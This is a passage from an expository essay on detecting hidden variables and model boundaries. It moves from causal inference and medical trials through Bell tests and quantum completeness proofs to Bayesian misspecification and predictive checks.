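- r₁₃ × r₂₄ = 0.63 × 0.48 = 0.3024
- r₁₄ × r₂₃ = 0.54 × 0.56 = 0.3024

The products always match, because each contains all four correlations with the factor once. These equalities are Spearman's tetrad conditions. If the scores affected one another directly, the products would usually differ. The products would also match if one score caused the other three, but an analyst can check for this, because the other three would then be uncorrelated among people with the same value of that score.

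The pattern is evidence of a common factor, but it doesn't prove that the factor is intelligence, or even that there is only one. In 1916 the psychologist Godfrey Thomson showed that many small causes, each affecting a random selection of the tests, can produce nearly the same pattern.

Search algorithms look for other traces. One of the best known, Fast Causal Inference, comes from 1995 work by Peter Spirtes, Christopher Meek and Thomas Richardson. It tests which variables are correlated, and which stay correlated when others are held fixed, then works out which causal diagrams, including those with hidden causes, could produce the results.

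Imagine that a seaside town has records of ice cream sales, drownings, the price of ice cream and the number of lifeguards.

1. Sales and drownings are correlated.
2. Price affects sales but is uncorrelated with drownings. If sales caused drownings, price would be correlated with drownings too.
3. The number of lifeguards affects drownings but is uncorrelated with sales. If drownings affected sales, lifeguards would be correlated with sales too.
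4. So neither causes the other, and something outside the records must affect both.

The algorithm can thus detect that a variable is missing, but it cannot identify the variable as hot weather. It assumes that effects do not cancel exactly. Step 2 would fail if sales did cause drownings and price had a second effect on drownings that exactly cancelled its effect through sales. Near-cancellation is a problem in finite data, and it hid Neptune's effect on Uranus for decades.

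Reasoners who assume that nothing is hidden can misread the same kind of evidence. In an example from *Causal Persuasion* (Burkovskaya and Starkov, 2026), a business school advertises to an employee. Ability and social skills affect both earnings and the chance of taking an MBA, but the degree adds nothing to earnings. Job experience also affects earnings. Experience is uncorrelated with having an MBA overall, but correlated with it among people who earn the same. The employee correctly infers that earnings do not cause people to take the degree, but wrongly concludes that the degree must raise earnings. Fast Causal Inference would allow for a hidden common cause.

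An employer who wants to correct the mistake has to name every common cause. If the employer mentions only ability, social skills still produce a correlation, which the employee will attribute to the degree. Burkovskaya and Starkov also prove that new variables can refute a causal model only if its omissions led the reasoner to add a false causal link or reverse a true one.

Judea Pearl, a computer scientist, found a different kind of trace in 1995. It concerns an instrument, which is something that affects the treatment people take but has no other route to the outcome and shares no hidden causes with it. Random assignment in a trial is meant to be one. If z is the assignment, x the treatment actually taken and y the outcome, and each has a limited number of possible values, a valid instrument must satisfy

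Σ_y max_z P(x, y | z) ≤ 1, for every x.

That is, for a given treatment, we find the highest probability of each outcome occurring together with that treatment under any one assignment, then add these probabilities. Suppose that in a trial 70 percent of the women assigned to placebo take no hormones and stay healthy, while 40 percent of the women assigned to hormones take none and fall ill. The total is at least 110 percent. If assignment matters only through the hormones taken, at least 70 percent of all the women would stay healthy without hormones and at least 40 percent would fall ill without them. These cannot both be true, because randomisation drew the two groups from the same population.

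A violation shows that assignment affects the outcome by some other route or was not random. Satisfying the inequality proves much less, since an invalid instrument can satisfy it too. Bell's inequality in quantum physics has a similar logic.

### Randomisation, negative controls and sensitivity analysis

Randomisation removes the bias by making Cov(X, U) zero, apart from chance, whatever U is, so the extra term in the formula disappears. In the Women's Health Initiative trial, the average age was 63.2 in one group and 63.3 in the other, and 10.5 percent of each group smoked. Of more than 20 characteristics that the Writing Group compared, the clearest difference was in past heart procedures, which 1.1 percent of one group and 1.5 percent of the other had undergone. With that many comparisons, chance alone would produce about one such difference. Nobody could check the balance of unmeasured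 factors in this way, but randomisation tends to balance them just as it does the measured ones.

The method still has assumptions. Assignment must affect health only through the treatment. However, an officer sometimes had to tell a woman's gynaecologist which pill she was taking, for example to manage bleeding, and that could have affected her care. Most women must also take the pills they are assigned, but about two in five stopped. Comparing the groups as originally assigned preserves the balance between them but makes the effect of the pills harder to measure. Randomisation also removes the bias from U without identifying U. The trial showed that something was wrong with the earlier estimates, but researchers needed further analysis to find the problem with timing.

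A negative control is a comparison in which the treatment should make no difference. If a difference appears, something else is producing it. In 1987 Diana Petitti and colleagues reported that oestrogen users in a Californian study had fewer deaths from heart disease, but the reduction in their deaths from accidents, suicide and homicide was even larger. Oestrogen is very unlikely to prevent homicide, so the users probably differed from other women in some way the study had not captured. This evidence of a missing variable was available 15 years before the Women's Health Initiative reported.

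Placebo data can also show that a variable is missing. In the Coronary Drug Project, an American trial in men who had survived a heart attack, 15 percent of those who took most of their placebo pills died within five years, compared with 28 percent of those who didn't. Adjusting for 40 measured characteristics only narrowed the gap to 16 versus 26 percent. Since the pills were inert, the men who took them reliably must have differed in some other way that affected survival. Users of hormone therapy may differ from non-users in the same way, since they are by definition people who keep taking their pills.

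A negative control works only if the treatment has no effect on it and the hidden factor affects both the control and the outcome of interest. Finding no association between hormone therapy and accidents is therefore only mildly reassuring, because some hidden factors affect the heart but not the risk of accidents.

Sensitivity analysis asks how strong a hidden factor would have to be to explain a result. Jerome Cornfield and colleagues used the idea in 1959 to defend the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer. If smokers have nine times the risk and smoking is harmless, some hidden cause must be at least nine times as common among smokers, and nobody could suggest a plausible one. Tyler VanderWeele and Peng Ding proposed a general version, the E-value, in 2017. For a relative risk R above 1, it is

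E = R + √(R × (R − 1)).

For a protective effect, R is one divided by the relative risk. The nurses' relative risk of 0.61 gives R = 1.64 and E = 2.66. A hidden factor could account for the apparent benefit if it multiplied the risk of heart disease by 2.66 and was 2.66 times as common among women who did not take hormones, even after adjustment for smoking, weight and the other measured factors. Explaining the whole difference between 0.61 and the trial's 1.29 would require R = 1.29/0.61 = 2.11, and both figures would have to be about 3.65. Few unmeasured traits are likely to be that strong, which fits Hernán and colleagues' finding that much of the difference had another source.

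However, the calculation assumes that a hidden factor of this kind is the only possible fault. An analyst who computed an E-value in 2000 might reasonably have decided that the benefit was real, because the formula does not include when the women started treatment.

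## The attempt to prove quantum mechanics complete

An analyst of medical data can always suspect one more unmeasured factor. In 1932 the mathematician John von Neumann published an argument that many physicists came to regard as proof that no such factor existed for atoms and electrons.

Quantum mechanics, the theory of matter and light on the smallest scales, mostly predicts probabilities. For example, measuring an electron's spin along any direction always gives +1 or −1 in suitable units. If the spin points at an angle θ to that direction, the probability of +1 is (1 + cos θ)/2. At 90 degrees this is one half, and nothing in the theory distinguishes the electrons that will give +1 from those that will give −1. Hidden variables would be further facts about each electron that settle the result in advance, or at least make it easier to predict. The probabilities would then reflect ignorance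 of those facts, as they do for a coin toss. Quantum mechanics is a complete model because it gives a probability for every result of every measurement it can describe.

### Von Neumann's additivity assumption

Slightly simplified, von Neumann's argument has five steps.

1. Each measurable quantity corresponds to a mathematical object called an operator, and the sum of two quantities corresponds to the sum of their operators.
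2. In any collection of systems, the average of a sum of quantities equals the sum of their averages, even if nobody can measure the quantities together.
3. It follows that the averages in any collection obey the standard quantum formula.
4. Under that formula, every collection gives varying results for at least some quantities.
5. If hidden variables settled every result, systems with the same quantum state and the same hidden values would form a collection whose results never varied. So there are no such variables.

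The weak point is step 2, the additivity assumption. Nobody can measure an electron's spin along x and along y at the same time, but quantum mechanics includes their sum as a quantity. Physicists measure the sum by turning the magnet halfway between x and y and multiplying the result by √2, so they always get +1.414 or −1.414.

Additivity holds for quantum states. Suppose many electrons all have spins pointing halfway between the x and y directions. Measuring the sum of the x and y components gives +1.414 for every electron. Along x, the probability of +1 is 85.4 percent, so the average is 0.707, and the same is true along y. The two averages add up to 1.414, as additivity requires.

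In a collection without variation, however, each average is the value that every member has. The values along x and y are each +1 or −1, so they can add up to −2, 0 or 2, but not to 1.414 or −1.414. Such collections could not exist if additivity applied to them, but there is no reason it should. Measuring the sum takes a separate experiment with the magnet in a third position, and the result need not equal the total of the x and y values, which that experiment does not measure.

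We can even write down hidden variables for a single spin. An arrow of length 1 represents the quantum state, and each electron also has a hidden arrow of length 1 that points in a random direction. A measurement gives +1 if the sum of the two arrows points less than 90 degrees away from the direction of measurement, and −1 otherwise. The hidden arrow's component along any direction is equally likely to be anything between −1 and 1, so the probability of +1 is (1 + cos θ)/2, as in quantum mechanics, where θ is the angle between the state arrow and the direction of measurement. Additivity fails for each electron in this model but holds on average.

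### Hermann, Bohm and Bell

The German philosopher and physicist Grete Hermann identified the problem in 1935. She wrote that the proof "stands or falls with this assumption" (translated by Mermin and Schack in *Homer nodded*, 2018). She accepted additivity for ordinary quantum states, but pointed out that it might fail in a subgroup selected by some new feature. Assuming that it held there meant assuming that no such features existed, which was what von Neumann had set out to prove. She added that the success of the theory's mathematics so far gave no reason to expect undiscovered laws to have the same structure. Her objection applies to any attempt to prove from a model's own rules that the model leaves nothing out.

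Few physicists noticed her paper. In 1952 the American physicist David Bohm published a working theory with hidden variables, developing an idea that Louis de Broglie had proposed in the 1920s. In Bohm's theory every particle always has a definite position, and a wave guides its motion. The theory gives the same predictions as quantum mechanics, but a measurement does not always reveal the value a quantity had beforehand. *Von Neumann's 'No Hidden Variables' Proof* (Bub, 2010) describes Bohm's example of a particle in a box. The particle is at rest, although quantum mechanics assigns it a high energy. Measuring its momentum changes the wave, which sets the particle moving left or right with equal probability.

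The physicist John Bell made Hermann's objection again in 1966, without knowing of her work. He also proved a better theorem, which requires additivity only for quantities that can be measured together. He then questioned that theorem's assumption that the result of a measurement does not depend on what else is measured at the same time. In a 1988 interview, Bell called von Neumann's proof "not merely false but foolish".

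Bub thinks this was unfair. If two quantities cannot be measured together, it is unclear what their sum means, so von Neumann used additivity to define it. On this reading, the proof shows that a theory with hidden variables cannot represent physical quantities by operators in the usual way. Dieks (2018), in *Von Neumann's Impossibility Proof*, adds that von Neumann never claimed to have excluded all hidden variables, and allowed that quantum mechanics might be false, though he thought this improbable. Mermin and Schack answer that step 1 already defines the sum through the operators, so additivity was a real assumption. Von Neumann concluded that hidden variables would require giving up the link between quantities and operators, but overlooked the much easier option of giving up additivity for the subgroups.

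Von Neumann's proof excludes only hidden variables that follow the existing theory's rules. It is hard to settle what he intended, but both sides agree that the proof does not exclude a theory like Bohm's.

### Einstein, Podolsky and Rosen

Albert Einstein, Boris Podolsky and Nathan Rosen argued in 1935 that quantum mechanics is incomplete. They counted a theory as complete only if every element of physical reality has a counterpart in it, which is a much stricter standard than answering every question that can be posed within the theory. They also proposed that if we can predict a quantity with certainty without disturbing the system, then something real corresponds to that quantity.

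Their example used position and momentum, but Bohm later gave a simpler version with spin. Two electrons can share a quantum state in which measuring their spins along the same direction always gives opposite results. Physicists call such particles entangled.

1. Someone measures the left electron along x. They can now predict with certainty the result of measuring the right electron along x.
2. If the electrons are far apart, the measurement on the left does not disturb the electron on the right. So the right electron already had a definite value along x.
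3. The person could have measured the left electron along y instead. By the same reasoning, the right electron also had a definite value along y.
4. No quantum state gives an electron definite values along both x and y.
5. So the quantum state does not describe everything about the right electron.

Einstein and his colleagues did not dispute any of the theory's predictions. They claimed to detect a missing variable without a residual, by combining those predictions with an assumption about distance (step 2). For almost 30 years, it seemed that no experiment could test this assumption.

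### Bell's inequality

In 1964 Bell proved that hidden variables cannot reproduce all the predictions of quantum mechanics if distant measurements do not affect each other. John Clauser, Michael Horne, Abner Shimony and Richard Holt published a simpler version in 1969. *Quantum Foundations Beyond Bell's Theorem* (Del Santo and Gisin, 2026) reviews that version together with later results.

A source sends one electron of each pair to a station on the left and the other to a station on the right. At each station, a device chooses between two directions of measurement. Suppose that hidden variables settle the results in advance. Each pair then has four values, each +1 or −1. They are a₀ and a₁ for the two directions on the left, and b₀ and b₁ for the two on the right. For each pair, let

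S = a₀b₀ + a₀b₁ + a₁b₀ − a₁b₁ = a₀(b₀ + b₁) + a₁(b₀ − b₁).

1. If b₀ and b₁ are equal, the second bracket is 0 and the first is 2 or −2. So S is 2 or −2.
2. If b₀ and b₁ differ, the first bracket is 0 and the second is 2 or −2. So S is again 2 or −2.
3. The average of S over many pairs therefore cannot exceed 2.
4. Nobody can measure all four values on one pair. But if the choice of directions is unrelated to the hidden values, the pairs measured in each combination are a fair sample, and experimenters can estimate the average of each product separately.

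Hidden variables that fix only the probabilities of the results at each station cannot exceed the limit either, because their predictions are averages over cases that each obey it.

In quantum mechanics, the average product of two results is −cos θ, where θ is the angle between the two directions. Suppose the left station uses 0 and 90 degrees, and the right station uses 225 and 135 degrees. In the first three combinations the directions are 135 degrees apart, so the average product is 0.707. In the last they are 45 degrees apart, so the average product is −0.707. Because the last term is subtracted in S, the total is 4 × 0.707, or about 2.83.

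The same result can be described as a game in which the two stations win a round if their results match in the first three combinations or differ in the fourth. They can win at most 75 percent of the time on average if hidden values are fixed in advance, but about 85 percent with entangled electrons.

Bell's limit, like Pearl's instrumental inequality, lets experimenters test an assumption about hidden causes without knowing what those causes are. They could therefore rule out variables that nobody had thought of.

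### The experiments of 2015

Experiments had exceeded Bell's limit for decades, but each left a loophole. In some, the measuring stations were so close together that a signal could have passed between them during the measurement. In others, the detectors missed many particles, and those they caught might have been unrepresentative. In 2015, three groups each closed both loopholes in a single experiment.

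The first was at Delft in the Netherlands, where Hensen, Bernien and colleagues placed electrons in diamond chips 1.3 km apart (*Experimental loophole-free violation of a Bell inequality using entangled electron spins*, 2015). Each station selected its direction and finished measuring in less than the roughly 4 microseconds light takes to travel between them. As *Loophole-Free Bell Tests and the Falsification of Local Realism* (2018) explains, each electron emitted a photon entangled with it, and bringing the two photons together entangled the electrons. In 245 trials the researchers found S = 2.42, with a standard error of 0.20. Hidden variables of the kind Bell considered would have at most about a 4 percent chance of producing a result at least that high.

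This would be modest evidence on its own, but the other two groups used photons and could measure far more pairs. The corresponding probability was less than one in 4 million for the experiment in Boulder, Colorado, and less than one in 10³⁰ for the one in Vienna.

### What the experiments did not exclude

The experiments ruled out hidden variables that satisfy two assumptions. Locality means that the result at one station does not depend on what happens at the other. Freedom of choice means that the choices of measurement direction are unrelated to the hidden variables. If hidden variables exist, at least one of these assumptions is false, but the data do not show which. Duhem described the same problem with failed predictions, which show that at least one of the assumptions behind them is false without identifying it.

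Bohm's theory gives up locality. The motion of one particle can depend instantly on a measurement far away, though nobody can use this to send a message. Experiments can test for influences that travel at a finite speed. Del Santo and Gisin describe one with photons 18 km apart, which found that any such influence would have to travel at least 10,000 times faster than light. A theorem shows that if influences travelled at any finite speed and still reproduced all quantum predictions, people could use them to send messages faster than light. Nobody has yet tested the predictions behind this theorem, and it does not apply to instantaneous influences.

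Bell's argument requires some freedom of choice, though very little is enough. Without any, the hidden values of each pair could match the directions about to be chosen at the stations, and S could exceed Bell's limit, reaching as high as 4. Experimenters use random number generators to make this implausible, but a sceptic can always suppose that some event in the distant past influenced both the generators and the electrons. Like the surveyors' land that repeats every 40 km, this supposition fits all the data but is extravagant.

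Del Santo and Gisin also describe networks of three stations that need no choice of measurement, because each station always makes the same one. The argument instead assumes that the network's three sources of particles are independent of one another, which the data cannot establish either.

### Colbeck and Renner on better predictions

Colbeck and Renner (2010, published 2011) argued in *No extension of quantum theory can have improved predictive power* that no hidden variable can even improve the odds of predicting a result, let alone determine it. Their argument allows the extra information to take any form, as long as it does not change and people could in principle access it at any time.

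Their proof starts with an entangled pair whose results always match when both stations measure along the same direction.

1. Choose 20 directions, 9 degrees apart, and assign them alternately to the left and right stations. Results for neighbouring directions differ only 0.6 percent of the time. The first and last directions are 171 degrees apart, and their results match only 0.6 percent of the time.
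2. Suppose that some extra information raises the probability of +1 in the first direction from 50 percent to p.
3. Results for the next direction are nearly always the same, so its probability of +1 must also be close to p. The same reasoning applies all the way along the chain.
4. The last direction nearly always gives the opposite result from the first, so its probability of +1 must also be close to 1 − p.
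5. Adding up the 20 small discrepancies, p and 1 − p can differ by at most 12.3 percentage points on average. So p is at most about 56 percent.

With 200 directions the limit falls to 50.6 percent, and with enough directions it comes as close to 50 as one likes. Colbeck and Renner then extend the result to other quantum states. They conclude that, if experimenters can choose measurements freely, "quantum theory really is complete".

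This theorem is the closest physicists have come to confirming that nothing is missing from quantum mechanics, but it depends on strong assumptions. One is that quantum mechanics predicts the right statistics and correctly describes microscopic processes, including the early stages of a measurement. The theorem therefore does not apply to a future theory with different statistics.

The other assumption is a demanding form of free choice. A choice may be related only to events in its future, meaning those that a light signal from it could reach. Step 3 depends on this because it requires that the choice at one station never change the odds at the other, even for someone with the extra information. In Bohm's theory, the choice does change those odds, so Colbeck and Renner say the theory violates free choice. Critics reply that experimenters can choose freely in Bohm's theory, which violates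 only locality. Colbeck and Renner's defenders answer that Bell used "free" in the same sense as they do. Whichever side is right about the word, the theorem excludes Bohm's theory by assumption.

*Observability and Predictability in Quantum and Post-Quantum Physics* (2024) objects that Colbeck and Renner do not make clear what counts as an extension. If extra information improved predictions, people could use it to select particles whose results departed from the quantum statistics, and quantum mechanics would fail for those particles.

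### Frauchiger and Renner's contradiction

The remaining way to find a boundary from inside a model is to derive a contradiction. Frauchiger and Renner tried to do this by applying quantum mechanics to people who are using it, in *Quantum theory cannot consistently describe the use of itself* (2018). They built on a 1967 thought experiment by the physicist Eugene Wigner, in which a friend measures a particle inside a sealed laboratory while Wigner, outside, treats the whole laboratory as one quantum system.

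The new version has four people, here called Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave. Alice and Bob are in separate sealed laboratories. Alice tosses a quantum coin that gives heads with probability 1/3 and tails with probability 2/3. After heads, she sends Bob an electron with its spin down. After tails, she sends one with its spin sideways, which Bob is equally likely to measure as up or down.

An outside observer uses quantum mechanics to assign each combination of results an amplitude, a number whose square is the combination's probability. The amplitude is √(1/3) for heads and down, for tails and down, and for tails and up. It is 0 for heads and up.

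Carol then measures Alice's entire laboratory, including Alice, without looking at the coin. One possible result, called "ok", has an amplitude equal to the amplitude for heads minus the amplitude for tails, all divided by √2. Dave does the same to Bob's laboratory, with down in place of heads and up in place of tails. Everyone knows the procedure.

1. If Alice gets tails, the amplitudes for down and up are equal and cancel in Dave's measurement. So Alice is certain that Dave will not get "ok".
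2. If Bob finds the spin up, the coin must have landed tails. Bob knows what Alice will have concluded, so he is also certain that Dave will not get "ok".
3. If Carol gets "ok", Bob cannot have found the spin down, because the amplitudes for heads and tails cancel in that case. He must have found it up, so Carol accepts his conclusion about Dave.
4. Carol announces "ok". Dave follows her reasoning and becomes certain that he will not get "ok".
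5. But the amplitude for both of them to get "ok" is ½ × √(1/3) × (1 − 1 + 1), or 0.289. Its square is 1/12, so in one round out of 12, on average, Dave gets the result that he was certain he would not get.

At least one of the argument's three assumptions must be false. The first is that people can be certain of anything to which quantum mechanics gives a probability of 1, even when it concerns a system that contains other people. The second is that they can adopt any conclusion that someone else using the same theory is certain of. The third is that nobody can be certain of two conflicting results.

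Frauchiger and Renner conclude that physicists cannot extend quantum mechanics to complex systems, "at least not in a straightforward manner". Their first version, *Single-world interpretations of quantum theory cannot be self-consistent* (2016), made the stronger claim that no account in which measurements have single outcomes can be consistent. *Wigner and his many friends* (2019) traces how they moderated this claim.

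If the argument works, the contradiction reveals a boundary without new data, but it does not show what is missing. Physicists disagree about which assumption to drop. Some think large systems do not obey quantum mechanics exactly, so they reject the first. Most versions of the traditional Copenhagen interpretation have to reject the second, according to Frauchiger and Renner's classification. The many-worlds interpretation, on which every possible result occurs in some branch of the universe, rejects the third.

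Other physicists deny that there is a contradiction. *How Quantum Mechanics can consistently describe the use of itself* (Lazarovici and Hubert, 2019) argues that it disappears once one describes the whole physical situation, and shows how this works in Bohm's theory. *Quantum mechanical rules for observed observers and the consistency of quantum theory* (Polychronakos, 2024) gives a simple example. Suppose Alice finds a spin up, and Carol then performs her kind of measurement on Alice. If Alice checks the spin again, she may find it down half the time, although nobody has touched it. People who are about to undergo such a measurement therefore cannot trust the usual rule for predicting later results. This applies to Alice in the thought experiment, because she predicts a result that Dave obtains only after Carol has measured her.

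Polychronakos accepts that Frauchiger and Renner's argument is valid, but thinks quantum mechanics itself requires this restriction on the first assumption. In their reply, del Rio and Renner (2024) emphasise that people inside and outside a laboratory divide the world differently into quantum and classical parts. The dispute is partly about whether the restriction was always part of quantum mechanics, in which case Alice misapplied the theory's rules, or whether it repairs a gap in those rules that the contradiction revealed.

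Nobody can perform Carol's measurement on a person, and ordinary experiments never lead to this contradiction. *The quantum agreement theorem* (García Díaz, Brandenburger and Scarpa, 2026) proves a related result about observers who know one another's probabilities. They must agree if their measurements are compatible. Otherwise they can continue to disagree, but making an ordinary classical record of the results restores agreement.

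## A Bayesian reasoner whose hypotheses leave out the truth

The people in Frauchiger and Renner's thought experiment reached a contradiction because they were certain of their conclusions. A more cautious reasoner could give each hypothesis a probability and adjust it as evidence arrives. Many statisticians, economists and philosophers regard this Bayesian approach as the ideal way to learn. It corrects many mistakes, but it cannot lead a reasoner to a hypothesis they left out at the start.

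Bayes' rule gives the probability of a hypothesis h after some evidence e:

P(h | e) = P(h) × P(e | h) / P(e).

P(h) is the prior, the probability of the hypothesis before considering the evidence. P(e | h) is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, and P(e) is its probability averaged over all the hypotheses.

Suppose a coin is equally likely to be fair or to have two heads. A flip lands heads with probability ½ if the coin is fair and 1 if it has two heads, so after one flip lands heads, the probability that the coin is fair falls to 1/3. After five heads in a row it is 1/33. If the sixth flip is tails, the probability that the coin has two heads drops to zero and stays there, because zero multiplied by anything is zero.

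A hypothesis that starts at probability zero also stays there, and any hypothesis nobody has thought of in effect starts at zero. Statisticians call a model misspecified if its hypotheses do not include the true one. The next section covers the problems with adding a catch-all hypothesis, meaning "something else", to address this.

### A coin that alternates

A gambler watches a coin that always alternates between heads and tails, starting with heads. In her model, every flip has the same probability of heads, θ, whatever happened before. She doesn't know θ, so she starts with a uniform prior, which treats all values from 0 to 1 as equally likely. Her model is complete, because it gives a probability for every possible sequence of flips. It is also misspecified, because no value of θ makes each flip the opposite of the last.

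After n flips with r heads, her probability that the next flip will be heads is (r + 1)/(n + 2). After 100 flips, 50 of them heads, her estimate of θ is 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.049. After 10,000 flips, the estimate is still 0.5 and the standard deviation is 0.005. She grows more confident in this estimate, and she is right that half of all flips land heads. But she thinks the next flip could go either way, when its outcome is certain.

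She misses the pattern because her model makes the order of the flips irrelevant. It gives a sequence of n flips with r heads the probability θʳ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ʳ, which depends only on the number of heads. She would have the same beliefs if all 50 heads had come first. A fair coin had only about a 1 in 10³⁰ chance of producing the sequence she saw, but the same is true of every other sequence of 100 flips.

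She would see the problem if she counted how often neighbouring flips differed. With a fair coin, the flips would differ in an average of 49.5 of the 99 neighbouring pairs, with a standard deviation of about 5. With this coin they differ in all 99, which is about ten standard deviations above that average.

She would also have found the pattern if she had given it any prior probability above zero. With a prior of one in a million, strict alternation would have become the more likely hypothesis after 20 flips, at about 66 percent. If the prior is zero, the probability stays at zero however many flips she sees.

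### Where beliefs settle

Bayes' rule compares hypotheses only with each other, so it favours the least bad one. Statisticians measure how bad a hypothesis is by its Kullback-Leibler divergence from the truth. For the gambler this is

D(θ) = the average, per flip, of ln(true probability of the result / its probability given θ).

Once the coin has started alternating, the true probability of each result is 1, and half the results are heads, so D(θ) = −½ ln θ − ½ ln(1 − θ). D is lowest at θ = 0.5, where it is 0.693, and it is 0.714 at θ = 0.6. After n flips, the ratio of the weight on 0.6 to the weight on 0.5 is e^(−n × (0.714 − 0.693)). Using unrounded values of D, this ratio is 13 percent after 100 flips and about one in 700 million after 1,000.

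This calculation uses only the difference between the two divergences. If the coin really were fair, the divergence at 0.5 would be zero instead of 0.693, but the gambler's relative weights would be the same. The 0.693 comes from the missing hypothesis, and it cancels out because every value of θ on her list has a divergence at least that large.

*Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect* (Berk, 1966) showed that, under certain conditions, a misspecified reasoner's beliefs end up within the set of hypotheses with the lowest divergence from the truth. *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics* (Kleijn and van der Vaart, 2006) proved a similar result for much larger models and worked out how fast the beliefs converge.

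Berk also showed that beliefs need not settle on one hypothesis in the set. Suppose the coin is fair and random, but the gambler considers only θ = ¼ and θ = ¾, which are equally far from the truth. Each head triples the odds in favour of ¾, and each tail divides them by three. After 10,000 flips, the numbers of heads and tails will typically differ by about 100, so she will be almost certain of one value, with odds of about 3¹⁰⁰ to 1. But the lead switches between heads and tails infinitely often, so she will later become almost certain of the other value. Someone who kept a record of her beliefs would see these reversals and could tell that something was wrong.

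A Bayesian reasoner can also fail to settle on the hypothesis closest to the truth in any reasonable time. Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, simulated data in which half the points were scattered around a flat line and the other half lay at a single spot on it. Their model assumed equal scatter everywhere. Of the model's hypotheses, the flat line was closest to the truth, but Bayesian updating favoured ever more complicated curves as the data grew. Updating worked well when they removed the points lying exactly on the line. They could also fix the problem by giving each observation less weight than Bayes' rule does.

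Even when beliefs reach the closest hypothesis, that hypothesis may be a poor guide to what the reasoner wants to know. Gelman and Shalizi (2010), in *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics*, note that misspecification can have anything from no effect to a profound effect on the quantity a scientist cares about. For example, the gambler's model gives excellent estimates of how many heads there will be next year but is useless for betting on the next flip.

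### Why a Bayesian expects to be well calibrated

A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, it rains on 30 percent of the days for which the forecast was 30 percent. Poor calibration would be a good sign of a faulty model, but Dawid (1982) proved in *The Well-Calibrated Bayesian* that a coherent forecaster, one whose probabilities obey the rules of probability theory, must assign probability zero to being poorly calibrated in the long run.

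In Dawid's theorem, a forecaster makes a prediction each day and learns the result before making the next one. Someone selects a set of days by any method, provided they decide whether to include each day before its result is known. If the set is infinite, the forecaster must give probability 1 to the claim that the proportion of those days on which the event occurs will converge with the average forecast for those days. The forecaster must be certain of this whether or not its model is any good.

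Dawid gives the example of someone who forecasts the maximum temperature in Denver. Each day the forecaster names a median, a temperature that they think the maximum is equally likely to be above or below. Suppose that over many days, 80 percent of the maximums are above the median. An outsider would conclude that the forecaster guesses too low. But the forecaster gives each maximum a 50 percent chance of being above that day's median, whatever happened on earlier days, so they can only regard this record as an extraordinary coincidence. Adjusting future forecasts to match it would be incoherent. Dawid thought this was a serious problem for the theory of coherence, since no realistic forecaster has such faith in their own calibration.

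In *A Subjectivist View of Calibration*, Kadane and Lichtenstein (1982) found that whether forecasters expect to be well calibrated depends on feedback. Forecasters who don't learn earlier outcomes expect to be well calibrated on a set of similar events only if they regard the events as independent. Oakes (1985) showed that a forecaster's certainty of being well calibrated never guarantees good calibration. For any forecaster, one can describe a world in which the forecasts fail, such as one where the chance of rain is 80 percent whenever the forecast is 30 percent.

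The gambler passes the ordinary calibration test because nearly all her forecasts are close to 50 percent and half the flips land heads. Dawid considered a similar case and recommended a sharper test, which uses only the flips that follow a head. Of the first 100 flips, 50 follow a head. Her average forecast for these is 52 percent heads, but they all land tails. Her model treats these flips like any others, so it gives her no reason to test them separately.

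### Predictive checks

Another way to test a model is to ask whether it could plausibly have produced the data. The statistician George Box argued for such checks in 1980. Gelman and Shalizi recommend a version called a posterior predictive check.

1. Fit the model to the data, which gives a probability for each value of θ.
2. Draw a value of θ using those probabilities, and use it to simulate a new data set of the same size.
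3. Repeat this thousands of times.
4. Choose a statistic, meaning a number that summarises some feature of the data, and compute it for the real data and for every simulation.
5. If the real value lies far outside the range of the simulated ones, the model has failed the check.

If the gambler chooses the number of heads, her simulations average 50, with a standard deviation of 7. The real number is exactly 50, so her model passes. If she chooses the number of changes between neighbouring flips, her simulations average 49, and only about one simulation in 10³⁰ would have as many as the 99 in the real flips.

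This second statistic also has limits. A coin that repeats the pattern heads, heads, tails, tails is just as predictable as the first coin, but counting changes between neighbouring flips won't reveal this.

| | Heads in 100 flips | Changes between neighbours (99 pairs) | Changes between flips two apart (98 pairs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average for a fair coin | 50 | 49.5 | 49 |
| Heads, tails, repeated | 50 | 99 | 0 |
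| Heads, heads, tails, tails, repeated | 50 | 49 | 98 |

Comparing flips two apart exposes both coins, but a longer repeating pattern could pass that check too. For any check based on short runs of flips, some predictable sequence will pass.

Choosing a statistic of the right general kind may not be enough either. Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, generated 50 data points from a curve with extreme outliers and fitted a straight line. To check for curvature, Kruschke measured whether the two end points were above the line and the two middle points below it. They were, but 11.6 percent of simulations showed at least as much curvature, so by the usual standards the straight line passed the check. The outliers had raised the model's estimate of the noise so much that the curve did not stand out. When Kruschke fitted a model that allowed for both curvature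 and outliers, the curvature was clear.

Gelman and Shalizi therefore accept that passing a check means little unless the check would probably have exposed the error. They also prefer graphs to single numbers, because a graph can show a problem that nobody planned to look for. For example, Gelman and a colleague studied what happens when American states redraw their electoral districts. They first modeled redrawing as shifting the advantage between the parties by a constant amount. Before they had a better model, a graph showed them that this was wrong and that redrawing mainly reduced whatever advantage a party already had.

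### Is checking Bayesian?

Gelman and Shalizi consider this kind of checking to be outside Bayesian reasoning. Bayes' rule can only lower the probability of one hypothesis by raising that of another, whereas a check can count against the whole list even when no alternative has been proposed. Some Bayesians have replied that the list should already contain every hypothesis one is willing to consider, so it makes no sense to reject all of it. Gelman and Shalizi answer that nobody can list all the hypotheses that might be right, and that in social science every model in use is known to be false.

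Kruschke agrees that checks are essential, but thinks they can be Bayesian. Some cognitive scientists explain perception itself as Bayesian inference, in which the mind has a huge stock of possible patterns and judges which best explains what the eyes receive. A statistician who spots a curve in a graph may be doing the same. Kruschke thinks the next step should be to build a larger model that includes the suspected pattern and estimate how strong that pattern is. Looking for a statistic that rejects the old model is too flexible, since people who want to reject a model can keep trying statistics until one works.

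Kruschke's advice is good when someone has already noticed a pattern. But the idea of looking at the order of the flips did not come from the gambler's coin model, whether or not we call the check Bayesian. If she noticed the alternation because she could already recognize such patterns, then the coin model was only part of what she was reasoning with. The full set of patterns she can recognize has a boundary too, and she would miss a pattern outside it.

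### Errors that attention protects

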